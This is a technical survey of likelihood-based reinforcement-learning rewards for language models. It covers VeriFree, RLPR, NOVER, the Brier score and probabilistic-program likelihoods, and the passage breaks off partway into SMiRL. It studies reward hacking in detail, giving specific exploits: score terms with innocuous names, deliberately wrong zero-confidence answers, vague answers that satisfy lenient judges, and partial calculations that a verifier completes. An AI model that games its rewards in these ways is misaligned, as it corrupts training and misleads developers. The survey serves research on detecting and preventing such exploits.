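With a confidence reward, the policy chooses the text whose probability is rewarded. When the training data contain a correct answer to each question, developers can instead reward the probability of that answer given the policy's reasoning. The policy then can't raise its reward by switching to text that is easier to predict.

The method doesn't need a program that can check answers, so it can use datasets of proofs or essays, which contain good examples even though no simple program could grade a new one. *DARL* (2026) traces the approach to an assumption that capable models produce consistent outputs and can evaluate their own work.

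### Reinforcement and supervision

Let π be the policy, x the question, z the reasoning and a* the known answer, also called the reference answer. The simplest version of the reward is

r(z) = log π(a* | x, z)

An update can raise the expected reward by changing which reasoning the policy writes, or by making a* more probable after the same reasoning. The gradient therefore has two parts, averaged over the policy's own reasoning:

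log π(a* | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z)

The term before the plus sign is ordinary reinforcement learning. As in GRPO, training compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The term after the plus sign is supervised learning, which directly raises the probability of the known answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that without reasoning, only the supervised term remains, and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

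The supervised part can train a model to give answers that contradict its reasoning, because it has full weight however bad the reasoning is. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, imagine a model whose reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The supervised part trains this model to write 6 after an argument for 7.

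Their method, VeriFree, removes the logarithm and uses π(a* | x, z) as the reward. This probability then weights both parts of the gradient, so reasoning that makes the right answer improbable has little influence. The reward also equals the chance that a sampled answer would match the reference exactly. On average, it gives the same training signal as a right-or-wrong reward based on exact matching, but with less noise, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples.

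### Other versions of the reward

A single improbable token can dominate the probability of a whole answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times as large in the second case, but the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore bases its reward on the mean, subtracts the mean that the same answer gets without reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

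Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 41.4% of the problems in TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems. Training with the mean as the reward raised its score to 55.4%, but when Yu and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole answer instead, the score fell to 33.5%. VeriFree avoids this problem by training only on answers shorter than seven tokens.

Tang and colleagues' JEPO keeps the logarithm but takes it after averaging the known answer's probability over a group of attempts. Suppose the answer has a probability of 50% after one attempt and 2% after another. The average of the two logarithms is −2.30, while the logarithm of the average probability, 26%, is −1.35. The logarithm of the average is the better estimate of how likely the model is to give the answer overall, and it becomes more accurate as the group grows. JEPO also weights the supervised part by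 each attempt's share of the total probability, so the second attempt gets 1/26 of the weight.

*NOVER* (2025) measures the perplexity of the known answer, which falls as the answer's tokens become more probable, and rewards each attempt according to its rank within the group. A copy of the policy, updated only occasionally during training, computes the perplexity.

RLPR and NOVER treat the score as a fixed number, so their gradients have no supervised part and can only reinforce what the policy already writes. *NOVER* illustrates this limit with questions that have a false premise, such as what a character thinks of a film that was discussed only while the character was away. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 23.4% of these questions correctly after NOVER training and 29.7% after supervised fine-tuning. NOVER training did worse because the model seldom refused to answer, which left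 few refusals to reinforce.

### Accuracy on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these rewards on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. The table shows results for Llama on MATH, with 32 attempts per question. Greedy accuracy is measured on the most probable answer after the reasoning, and sampled accuracy on an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of known answer |
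|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.13% | 10.77% | 67.29 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.74% | 41.36% | 13.87 |
| Log-probability | 43.30% | 34.66% | 2.21 |
| VeriFree | 44.19% | 41.39% | 7.14 |
| Mean token probability | 43.95% | 38.38% | 2.95 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.43% | 10.00% | 2.63 |

The log-probability reward matched the right-or-wrong reward on greedy accuracy, but its sampled accuracy was almost seven points lower. Its perplexity was far better, at 2.21 compared with 13.87, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 45% and 7%.

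A simple example shows how one reward can produce both results. Suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning, the known answer is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it gives A a probability of q, its average log reward is

0.6 · log q + 0.4 · log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.6. With VeriFree the average is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Both models give A as their greedy answer and are right 60% of the time. When they sample, the VeriFree model is still right 60% of the time, but the log-trained model is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. In return, the log-trained model never treats the correct answer as impossible, which the VeriFree model does in every case where the answer is B.

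The lower sampled accuracy therefore does not mean that the model knows less, and greedy search removes the disadvantage. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found an even larger gap on DeepScaleR, a harder set of mathematics problems. There the Llama model trained on log-probability had an accuracy of 17.97% with sampling and 32.40% with greedy search, while the one trained on the right-or-wrong reward had 28.54% and 28.55%.

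The evidence that rewarding log-probability improves greedy accuracy is weaker. With 32 attempts per question, this reward beat the right-or-wrong reward in three of four combinations of model and dataset, but it lost in three of the four when there were only four attempts. Each result is an average of only two runs.

### The collapse of reasoning on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs, with four attempts per question and no KL penalty. A program can't easily check a new proof, so they measured the likelihood of known proofs kept out of training. The table shows the results for Llama. The lengths include formatting tokens, which account for the 5 tokens in the last row.

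| Training | Average log-probability per token | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474.0 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | 9.1 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34.1 |
| Mean token probability | −1.116 | 9.1 |
| VeriFree | −1.286 | 469.6 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | −1.113 | 5.0 |

With the log-probability reward, the model almost stopped reasoning and predicted the proofs as well as a model trained only with supervision. Qwen's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and it also assigned the proofs the same likelihood as a supervised model did. With VeriFree, the model kept reasoning but learned nothing, because the reward is the probability of the whole proof, which is too small to learn from. At a natural log-probability of −1.287 per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

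When the answers were short, the log-probability reward also shortened the reasoning at first, but the length later recovered. VeriFree and the right-or-wrong reward did not cause this initial drop.

The shortening begins because longer reasoning tends to make the known answer less probable under the starting model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this tendency among attempts at the same question, after generating 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions. On proofs, the correlation between length and the answer's probability was slightly positive when they pooled all the questions, but training compares only attempts at the same question, so the negative correlation is the one that affects it. The known answer was also more probable directly after the question than after the starting model's own reasoning. VeriFree's reward showed no such correlation with length.

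They are less sure why the reasoning never recovers on proofs. Short reasoning may improve sooner because long reasoning contains more choices, which makes it harder to learn which ones helped. However, this doesn't explain why VeriFree shows no dip on short answers. Alternatively, a long answer may give the model time to reason internally while it processes the answer's tokens, so it has less need for written reasoning.

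The way the reward scores a proof may also contribute. The model predicts each token of the known proof after seeing all the correct tokens before it, so it is given most of the steps it would otherwise have to find by reasoning. If it reasons toward a different valid proof, the known one could even become less probable.

### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning. The length penalty subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token by which the reasoning fell short of a threshold of 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. They chose this amount to roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its reasoning in the first 40 steps of earlier runs. Both penalties preserved the reasoning, but the known answers ended up less probable than in runs without them.

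To get the model used to answering after reasoning, another experiment added a training stage before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learned to predict known proofs that followed its own reasoning, while the reasoning itself was left untrained. The length of the reasoning then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the likelihood of the proofs still only matched the level reached by supervised training.

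RLPR's subtraction might keep the policy from shortening its reasoning, though this is untested. If the reasoning in every attempt at a question makes the answer less probable than it would be with no reasoning, clipping sets every reward to zero, so the policy gains nothing by cutting its reasoning to get back to that level. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a mean-probability reward without this step.

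More training may also help. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than supervised training did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say those runs lasted about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate.

### Whether the collapse is exploitation

The collapse resembles reward hacking in that the policy dropped the behaviour developers wanted to train. But the rise in likelihood was a real improvement in what the reward measures, because the model became better at predicting correct proofs it had not seen in training. Models that were forced by penalties to keep reasoning predicted the proofs less well, which also suggests that the improvement was real. In the failures of rewards for the policy's own text, by contrast, scores rose as the text turned into loops.

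Reasoning did not raise the policy's reward, so it was reasonable for the policy to almost stop reasoning. This may not have been best in the long run. If the JEPO results hold, the policy could have learned useful reasoning, but only after much longer training, and a policy that has almost stopped reasoning writes few long attempts to learn from.

Neither study establishes whether the models became better at writing proofs, because both evaluated proofs by the likelihood of the known text. A model can predict the next line of a correct proof without being able to find the proof on its own. Developers who want a model that can find proofs would need to grade what it writes.

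### Exploits of the reasoning and the format

*NOVER* documents clearer cases of reward hacking. When the only rewards were for low perplexity and correct formatting, some policies wrote very long, garbled reasoning with broken formatting. Others wrote almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's subject. The paper attributes both failures to a scorer that no longer matched the policy as it changed.

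The perplexity formula may also have encouraged the long outputs. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the known answer's tokens and n is the number of tokens of reasoning, NOVER computes

exp(−ℓ / (1 + log n))

and prefers lower values. The paper includes the length term to reduce a bias in perplexity. But with ℓ = −2, reasoning of 100 tokens gets a value of 1.43 and reasoning of 1,000 tokens gets 1.29, although the answer is equally probable after both. The longer reasoning would still win if it lowered ℓ to −2.7. This can't explain the policies that stopped reasoning, so the mismatch with the scorer probably mattered too.

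Three changes together fixed the problem. Every 100 steps, training moved the scorer a tenth of the way towards the current policy. An efficiency reward favoured attempts that had lower perplexity and fewer tokens than others in the group. Attempts with broken formatting lost all their other rewards. Updating the scorer alone helped a lot, but long outputs still appeared occasionally. With only the other two changes, the policy repeatedly broke down and recovered. With all three, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

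A subtler exploit would be reasoning that makes the wording of the known answer more likely without getting its content right. Suppose the answer has nine tokens of standard wording, each with an initial probability of 0.6, and one content token with an initial probability of 0.1.

| Effect of the reasoning | Mean token probability | Probability of whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.001 |
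| Raises only the content token, to 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.009 |
| Raises only the wording tokens, to 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.039 |

Both measures give a higher score to the reasoning that improves only the wording, and taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking. RLPR's subtraction doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the same amount from every attempt at a question.

The papers on NOVER, RLPR and VeriFree report no policy that learned this trick, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the reward depends on how the answer is written. If the known answer is 8/5, a model that puts most of its probability on 1.6 gets little reward, even though the two are equal. Accepting several correct forms of each answer improved their results slightly.

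Yu and colleagues tested the reward against human judgments of correctness, using 50 questions from each of two datasets and eight responses per question. On general questions, a rule-based checker ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 61% of the time, and a trained verifier model did so 69% of the time. The mean token probability did better than both and was almost uncorrelated with response length. But the responses came from a model that had not been trained on this reward, so the test can't show whether the ranking would stay accurate under optimisation.

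Formatting can disrupt training even without an exploit. The character that closes the tag before an answer can merge with the answer's first character into a single token, so when the known answer is attached to the reasoning, the tokens where they join may differ from those the model would normally generate. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by cutting the text just before that character, and training was unstable when they didn't. Yu and colleagues found that VeriFree's accuracy was 8 points lower with one of three prompt templates, while RLPR worked about equally well with all of them.

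Language-model judges and trained verifiers can also be exploited. When *NOVER* used a language model as a lenient judge, the policy learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted, and the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell to 3.8%. With a trained verifier, the policy sometimes wrote only the first steps of a calculation, and the verifier completed the calculation and rewarded the policy for it. The model trained with this verifier reached 30.0% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for NOVER. For questions that are hard to check, a reward based on the likelihood of a known answer can therefore be harder to exploit than a judge.

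### Stated confidence

A log score becomes easier to exploit when the policy can choose what it has to predict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to write an answer followed by a number q, their confidence that the answer is right. With a log score, the reward would be

1 + log q if the answer is right, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong

The logarithm is the log-likelihood of the outcome under the model's stated confidence q, and the 1 is a bonus for being right. For a given answer, the average reward is highest when q equals the true chance p that the answer is right. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can make the outcome perfectly predictable by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating q = 0, which earns log 1 = 0.

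An honest attempt can earn less than that. With q = p, the average reward is

p + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

Damani and colleagues instead use the Brier score, subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence q from the reward for correctness. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. When q equals the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p².

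| Chance of being right | Average reward, log score | Average reward, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The log score gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success, whereas the expected reward under the Brier score always rises with the chance of success.

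The difference arises because the log score has no lower bound. If a model gives 1% confidence to an answer that turns out to be right, its reward is 1 + log 0.01 = −3.6, while a wrong answer at the same confidence gets −0.01. Under the Brier score, the penalty for low confidence in a right answer never exceeds the bonus for being right. A larger bonus reduces the problem with the log score but can't remove it. With a bonus of 10, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only when the attempt has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

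Damani and colleagues tested this with a simple prediction task. They showed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and it had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0. With the log score, the model soon gave this answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. Even good predictions were usually wrong, so answering −1 got a higher reward under the log score on nearly every question.

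The exploit did not appear on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% with the log score, 62.1% with the Brier score and 63.0% with a right-or-wrong reward. Damani and colleagues suggest that exploitation depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may matter too, because the prediction task offered the exploit explicitly, while on HotpotQA the policy would have had to discover it. The HotpotQA accuracies are also for questions with all the necessary paragraphs. A third of the training questions had none of them, and a deliberately wrong answer would increase the reward most on those questions.

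A bounded score is safe only when combined with the bonus for correct answers. Damani and colleagues also took a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions and trained it on the Brier score alone. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, where the model assesses its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

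## Programs that report their own likelihood

Statisticians often choose the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, by Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, uses this probability as a reward. The data are fixed, but a language model writes the program that computes the data's likelihood.

In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) aim to automate statistics by using a language model to propose a model, fit it to data, look for mismatches and try again. They have it express each model as a probabilistic program because language models write code reliably and general-purpose methods can fit any such program.

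### How a program computes a likelihood

A probabilistic program describes how the data might have arisen. As it runs, it keeps a weight, which starts at 1, and it uses three operations:

- **Sample** draws an unknown quantity, such as a coin's chance of heads, from a distribution.
- **Observe** takes a data point and a distribution, and multiplies the weight by the probability of that data point.
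- **Score** adds any number the programmer likes to the logarithm of the weight.

The marginal likelihood Z(y) of the data y is the average final weight over everything the program could have sampled. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads θ, this is

Z(y) = ∫ prior(θ) · p(y | θ) dθ

Suppose a program draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then observes three flips. Its marginal likelihood is 1/4 for three heads, 1/4 for three tails and 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. These eight numbers add up to 1, as probabilities should. The reward is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so this program receives −1.39 on three heads and −2.48 on a mixed sequence.

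If the probabilities a program assigns to all possible sequences of coin flips add up to 1, none of them can exceed 1, so the program cannot earn a reward above zero.

### Likelihood hacking

Karwowski and colleagues say that a program hacks the likelihood when its total

M = sum of Z(y) over all possible data y

is not 1. For continuous data, the sum becomes an integral. The reward then splits into two parts:

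log Z(y) = log M + log (Z(y) / M)

The second part is the log-probability of the data under a properly normalised version of the program, so it measures fit. The first part is the same for all data and does not measure fit, so a policy can raise its reward just by raising M. Energy-based models also have an unknown normaliser, but it cancels when a single model ranks different outputs. It does not cancel here because each program has its own normaliser.

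The table compares an honest program for three flips of a fair coin with four altered versions. Each program treats all eight possible sequences alike.

| Program | Reported value per sequence | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fair coin | 1/8 | 1 | −2.08 |
| Adds each flip's distribution to itself | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Never observes the flips | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Adds a score term of 10 | 2,753 | 22,026 | 7.92 |
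| Observes each flip twice | 1/64 | 1/8 | −4.16 |

Adding a distribution to itself doubles the probability of every data point, which raises the score by log 2, or 0.69 nats (units of natural logarithm), per flip. The program in the second row therefore scores 0 regardless of the flips. This useless program scores higher than a perfect model of the earlier coin with 90% heads, which averages only −0.325 per flip.

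Ignoring the data has the same effect, because the weight stays at 1. A score term is the most powerful exploit, since it can add any amount.

Observing the same flip twice breaks normalisation but lowers the reward here, because it multiplies the likelihood by a second probability below 1. With continuous data, the second observation can raise the reward. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, so observing a value there a second time adds another 1.38 nats.

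A program can also use the outcome to set its prediction. One program from the experiments computed each coin's chance of heads from the flip itself. In exact arithmetic, it assigns probability 1 to whichever side came up, so its reward is always 0. A program without access to the flips could also get a reward of 0 on any one sequence, so detecting the exploit requires adding up the probabilities assigned to all eight sequences, which total 8 instead of 1.

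### What the trained model wrote

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming, that explain three coin flips. At each step, the model wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts. The researchers estimated the marginal likelihood with sequential Monte Carlo, which tracks 500 weighted guesses about the unknown quantities. They capped the reward at +20 to keep training stable and excluded from the update any program that failed to run. The system prompt listed PyMC's score operation, `pm.Potential`, among the permitted constructs.

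Every five steps, they took 5 to 10 programs and ran each one on all eight possible sequences. A program failed this check if log M was more than 0.05 from zero, meaning M was below about 0.95 or above about 1.05.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
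| Programs at the cap of +20 | 5 | 12 |
| Highest failure rate in one check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

In each run, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 failed. Unusually high rewards lay between +7 and +20, and every program with a reward above +3 contained a score term. The simplest score term added a constant 9.21 nats, which multiplies the reported probability of every sequence by about 10,000. Three programs across the two runs used the same formula, −log p − log(1 − p), where p is the chance of heads. This formula adds at least 1.39 nats and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

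Many of the score terms had respectable names, such as "regularisation", "smoothness" or "bias_prior". Regularisation normally penalises implausible parameter values. In one program, the term with this name was

−10 · log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶)

which adds 23 nats at p = 0.6 and 138 at p = 0.5. The names could mislead a human reviewer, but they are poor evidence that the model was hiding anything. Programmers do use score terms for regularisation, so the model may just have been copying a common label.

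A reward below zero doesn't prove that a program reports its likelihood correctly. One program, whose M was about 4, added log 4 (1.39 nats) to its reward and still earned only −0.51. Without the bonus it would have earned −1.90, an ordinary result.

The exploits remained rare. Fewer than 0.4% of valid programs in either run had a reward above 0, and most programs with a score term had a reward of 0 or less. In a larger audit of six runs without any safeguard, 11 of 961 sampled programs (1.1%) failed the test on all eight sequences. For comparison, seven untrained language models wrote 1,400 programs, and a rule-based classifier flagged 0.79% of them as exploits.

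The paper concludes that training drove violations well above this baseline, but the evidence is weak. A rate of 12.5% in a periodic check can mean that one program in eight had a violation. The audit's 1.1% is close to the baseline, though the two figures come from different tests and different models. One exploit that scored +7.62 also came from the batch numbered step 0, which suggests that the model could write such programs before any training. The runs do show that the policy's ordinary outputs include exploits, and that these receive much higher rewards than programs without violations.

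GRPO should reinforce these exploits strongly. If it compares all 160 programs for a prompt, only one is an exploit, and the others all earn about the same reward, the exploit gets an advantage of about 12.6 and each of the others gets about −0.08. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is the same whether it earns 5 or 20, so the reward cap does little to weaken the reinforcement. Each run lasted fewer than 30 steps, so it is not known whether the exploits would eventually have become dominant.

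### Larger exploits in regression

A second experiment used Stan, another probabilistic programming language, and a harder task. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had to write regression models that predict a number y from a number x. For each of eight data points held out of fitting, the reward was

log Z(training data and new point) − log Z(training data)

averaged over the eight points. For an honest program, this is the log-density it predicts for new data. Densities can exceed 1, so a positive reward no longer proves anything, and the researchers had to integrate over all possible values of y to check a program.

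The most striking exploit was a program that received a reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. A regression model's score normally falls as the squared distance between its predictions and the data grows. This program added the squared distances to its score instead, so worse predictions received higher rewards. Other programs multiplied the log-density by a negative number, which had much the same effect.

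Training never converged on these programs, although they appeared repeatedly. The share of groups that contained an exploit seemed to rise, but the 95% confidence interval for the trend included zero. Meanwhile, the policy's output became less varied, until only about 5% of its programs were unique and most were correct models with unremarkable scores. This mode collapse probably happened before the exploits could spread. Karwowski and colleagues did not test whether a penalty for low entropy would have let them spread.

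The prompts gave the model some help. One showed it how to write a score term, using code that scored y twice and was introduced as "a compact high-score pattern". That code earns a poor score, and the researchers deliberately kept high-scoring exploits out of the examples.

### The same error in a public contest

Likelihood scores can fail this way without any reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI opened Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, using at most ten minutes on eight processors. The score, bits per byte, is the negative base-2 log-probability of a test text divided by the text's length in bytes, so lower is better (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026, *Parameter Golf*). The starting model scored 1.2244, and the best verified entry reached 1.058 after six weeks.

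One entry, which reported a score of 0.3922, combined a neural network with a table of how often each token had followed the preceding ones. To save space, the table let unrelated entries share cells, which inflated the counts. *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) found that the code divided the correct token's count by the count for its context instead of by the total count of all 1,024 possible tokens.

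For example, suppose a context has occurred 10 times and shared cells give each of the 1,024 possible tokens a count of 5. The faulty code gives the correct token a probability of 5/10, whichever token that is, so the model appears to need one bit per token. But the probabilities add up to 512. Dividing each count by the true total of 5,120 gives every token a probability of 1/1,024, so the model needs ten bits per token, which is no better than guessing.

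With the right denominator, the entry's score rose to 1.51, worse than the 1.15 of its neural network alone. The entrant agreed that the table's entire gain had come from shared cells, and closed the entry. Reviewers rejected a similar entry because it did not renormalise its counts and its method of mixing probabilities used the correct token in advance.

According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, and agents sometimes copied invalid ideas from entries with unusually strong scores. People and agents seeking better scores can therefore spread an exploit, much as training would.

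Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9, which they suspected of using the test data. The corrected entry shows that bad normalisation can also produce such scores. An entry with a smaller normalisation error could have scored above 0.9 and not been excluded. They found that blending in token counts was the only technique with a clearly positive effect among already competitive entries, and this result would be worth checking for normalisation errors.

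### A language without the exploits

Running a program on every possible data set works for three coin flips, but 100 flips have about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Karwowski and colleagues therefore define a restricted language in which every program is properly normalised. It has three rules:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, the value is free for any use, such as predicting the next data point.
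2. There is no score operation.
3. A program can't add one distribution to another. It can still mix them with weights that add up to 1.

The first rule prevents a program from ignoring data, observing them twice or reading them early. A program may choose between two models at random if both use the same data, but it can't base that choice on data it has not yet observed.

The proof goes through the ways of building a program and shows that each one keeps the total at 1. The idea is easiest to see with two coin flips. Under the rules, the program must report

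Z(y₁, y₂) = q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁)

where each factor is a proper distribution. For any fixed first flip, the second factor adds up to 1 over heads and tails. That leaves q(y₁), which also adds up to 1. The same argument works for any number of data points, and for continuous data with integrals in place of sums.

Once M is 1, the likelihood is a sound measure of fit. If new data come from a true distribution h, the expected reward of a program with distribution q is

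average of log h(y) − KL(h‖q)

The first term doesn't depend on the program, so the policy can raise the expected reward only by bringing q closer to h. This holds only if the policy doesn't choose the data. Language models are also properly normalised, but they still give high likelihood to repetitive text, which an optimiser can exploit when it chooses the text and the model stays fixed.

### Checking real programs

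PyMC and Stan both allow the forbidden operations, as do most similar languages. The researchers wrote a checker for each.

SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before it runs and rejects score terms, custom densities and observations that don't use the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest coin model. This test was fairly easy, because the exploits were picked from the highest-scoring programs and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to catch them all. SafePyMC also rejected all 116 programs with a reward above zero among 37,339 valid programs from training. It can't give a full guarantee, because Python code can alter a model while it runs.

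SafeStan checks Stan programs, whose text determines much more of their behaviour. In a 12-step training run, the researchers translated the generated PyMC programs into Stan and penalised those that failed a lightweight version of the check. Only eight of 4,800 programs were penalised, and five of those merely mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment, so the checker caught three real violations.

According to the paper's abstract, SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In the audit on all eight sequences, none of the 218 programs from training with SafeStan failed, compared with 11 of 961 from training without safeguards. But if the true failure rate had stayed at 1.1%, a sample of 218 would contain no failures about 8% of the time. The proof is much stronger evidence for the approach than this experiment is.

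The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge. It labelled five of 9,203 programs as likelihood hacking, and three of those received a penalty because its confidence was at least 80%. None of the 420 programs audited from this run failed the audit. A judge can handle code in any language, but unlike the restricted language, it comes with no proof that it will catch a new exploit.

To see how much the rules would hamper ordinary work, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 public Stan models and had a language model try to translate each one into SafeStan. They then ran the translated models to confirm that the results matched those of the originals.

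| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible without changes | 315 | 27% |
| Compatible with minor changes | 406 | 35% |
| Not compatible | 442 | 38% |

The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was an improper prior, which spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range, so it has no finite total. Such a model can still estimate its parameters sensibly, but it has no valid marginal likelihood, so it would be unsuitable for this reward anyway. Another 40 models used score terms to build mixtures, which SafeStan could support directly. The researchers expect that 79.5% of the models would be compatible if they used proper priors and SafeStan had a mixture operation. The rest include more specialised models, such as those for survival studies in which some patients leave before the end.

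### What normalisation does not guarantee

A normalised program can still overfit. If the reward uses data that the policy has seen, the policy can write a program that gives those data a probability of 1. With coin flips this gives a reward of only 0, but with continuous data the reward has no upper limit. A normal distribution centred on a known value has a peak density of about 400 at a standard deviation of 0.001, and about 400,000 at 0.000001. Both distributions are normalised, but neither predicts anything new. Scoring held-out data, as in the regression experiment, removes this exploit as long as the policy can't see or guess those data.

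Even a program that follows every rule can report an infinite density at a single value. One example is a normal distribution centred on zero whose standard deviation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Very small standard deviations make the density infinite at exactly zero, although the total over all values is still 1. In theory, continuous data equal zero with probability zero, but real measurements are usually rounded and may contain many exact zeros.

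The proof also applies only to the exact marginal likelihood, but training uses an estimate computed with limited precision. A calculation can overflow, and a Monte Carlo estimate can be far too high for a model that is hard to sample from. A policy rewarded for the estimate could learn to write programs on which the estimator fails. The judge found no examples of this in its run, but those programs described only coin flips. Karwowski and colleagues expect more opportunities for this kind of exploit in models that need rougher approximations, such as large simulations.

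## Agents rewarded for predictable observations

Even a properly normalised likelihood reliably measures fit only if the policy doesn't choose the data. An agent that acts in the world chooses much of its data, so it can raise a likelihood reward by seeking out whatever is easiest to predict.

### The dark-room problem

In the extreme case, an agent rewarded for predictable observations finds a dark, silent room and never leaves. Critics raised this objection, known as the dark-room problem, against theories that the brain minimises surprise, the negative log-probability of its sensory input. The best known of these theories is Karl Friston's free-energy principle.

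Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the dark-room objection in a dialogue, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the input. The input in a dark room has low entropy, H(s), but the relevant quantity is H(s | m), the average surprise given the agent's model m. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing world finds the room surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling animals expect darkness and stay. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), such expectations can be learned or innate, like an aversion to dehydration.

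Thornton objects that almost any behaviour can minimise surprise under some model. He imagines robots with cameras that notice a pink blob in a football stadium. One robot's model comes from the statistics of the image itself, so it finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. Another expects fine texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands the world as people do, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy (an upper bound on surprise).

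An artificial agent that expects a varied world may still prefer a dark room. Suppose its model gives the dark room a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among 1,000 lively scenes. The dark room is then the mode, like the copyright notice, and the agent is least surprised there. It prefers the lively scenes only if the model gives the dark room a probability below about one in a thousand. More generally, if the scenes outside have entropy H, the room's probability must be below roughly exp(−H), a limit that shrinks as the world becomes more varied.

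Models that predict each observation from recent ones have a further weakness, because they can penalize an agent heavily for entering the dark room but barely penalize it for staying. Suppose an agent earns −3 per step in a lively world, but in the dark room it earns −20 on the first step and −0.01 on each later one. By the seventh step, the agent in the dark room has the higher total. The model must also be hard to revise, because an agent that keeps learning from its observations will come to expect darkness.

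Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that hunger would not necessarily make a surprise-minimiser leave a dark room, since hunger there grows predictably. They also worry that Friston's reply explains too much. If people leave because they predict that they won't linger, a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind but less so for an engineer, who can choose the agent's expectations, although those expectations then serve the same purpose as a hand-written reward. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people, arguing that "optimistic" predictions bring desires back into a theory meant to do without them.

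Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent minimising free energy over a long period should explore now to predict better later. Their formula includes a term that rewards expected information gain. Sun and Firestone respond that Seth and colleagues do not specify the length of the period, and that people also replay favourite songs from which they learn little.

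### SMiRL

The SMiRL agents trained by Berseth and colleagues start with no expectation of a varied world. In the basic version, each episode works as follows:

1. The policy receives the current state, the time step and the parameters of a density fitted to the states seen so far in the episode.
2. It chooses an action, which leads to a new state s.
3. The reward is log p(s) under that density.
4. The program adds s to the record and refits the density.

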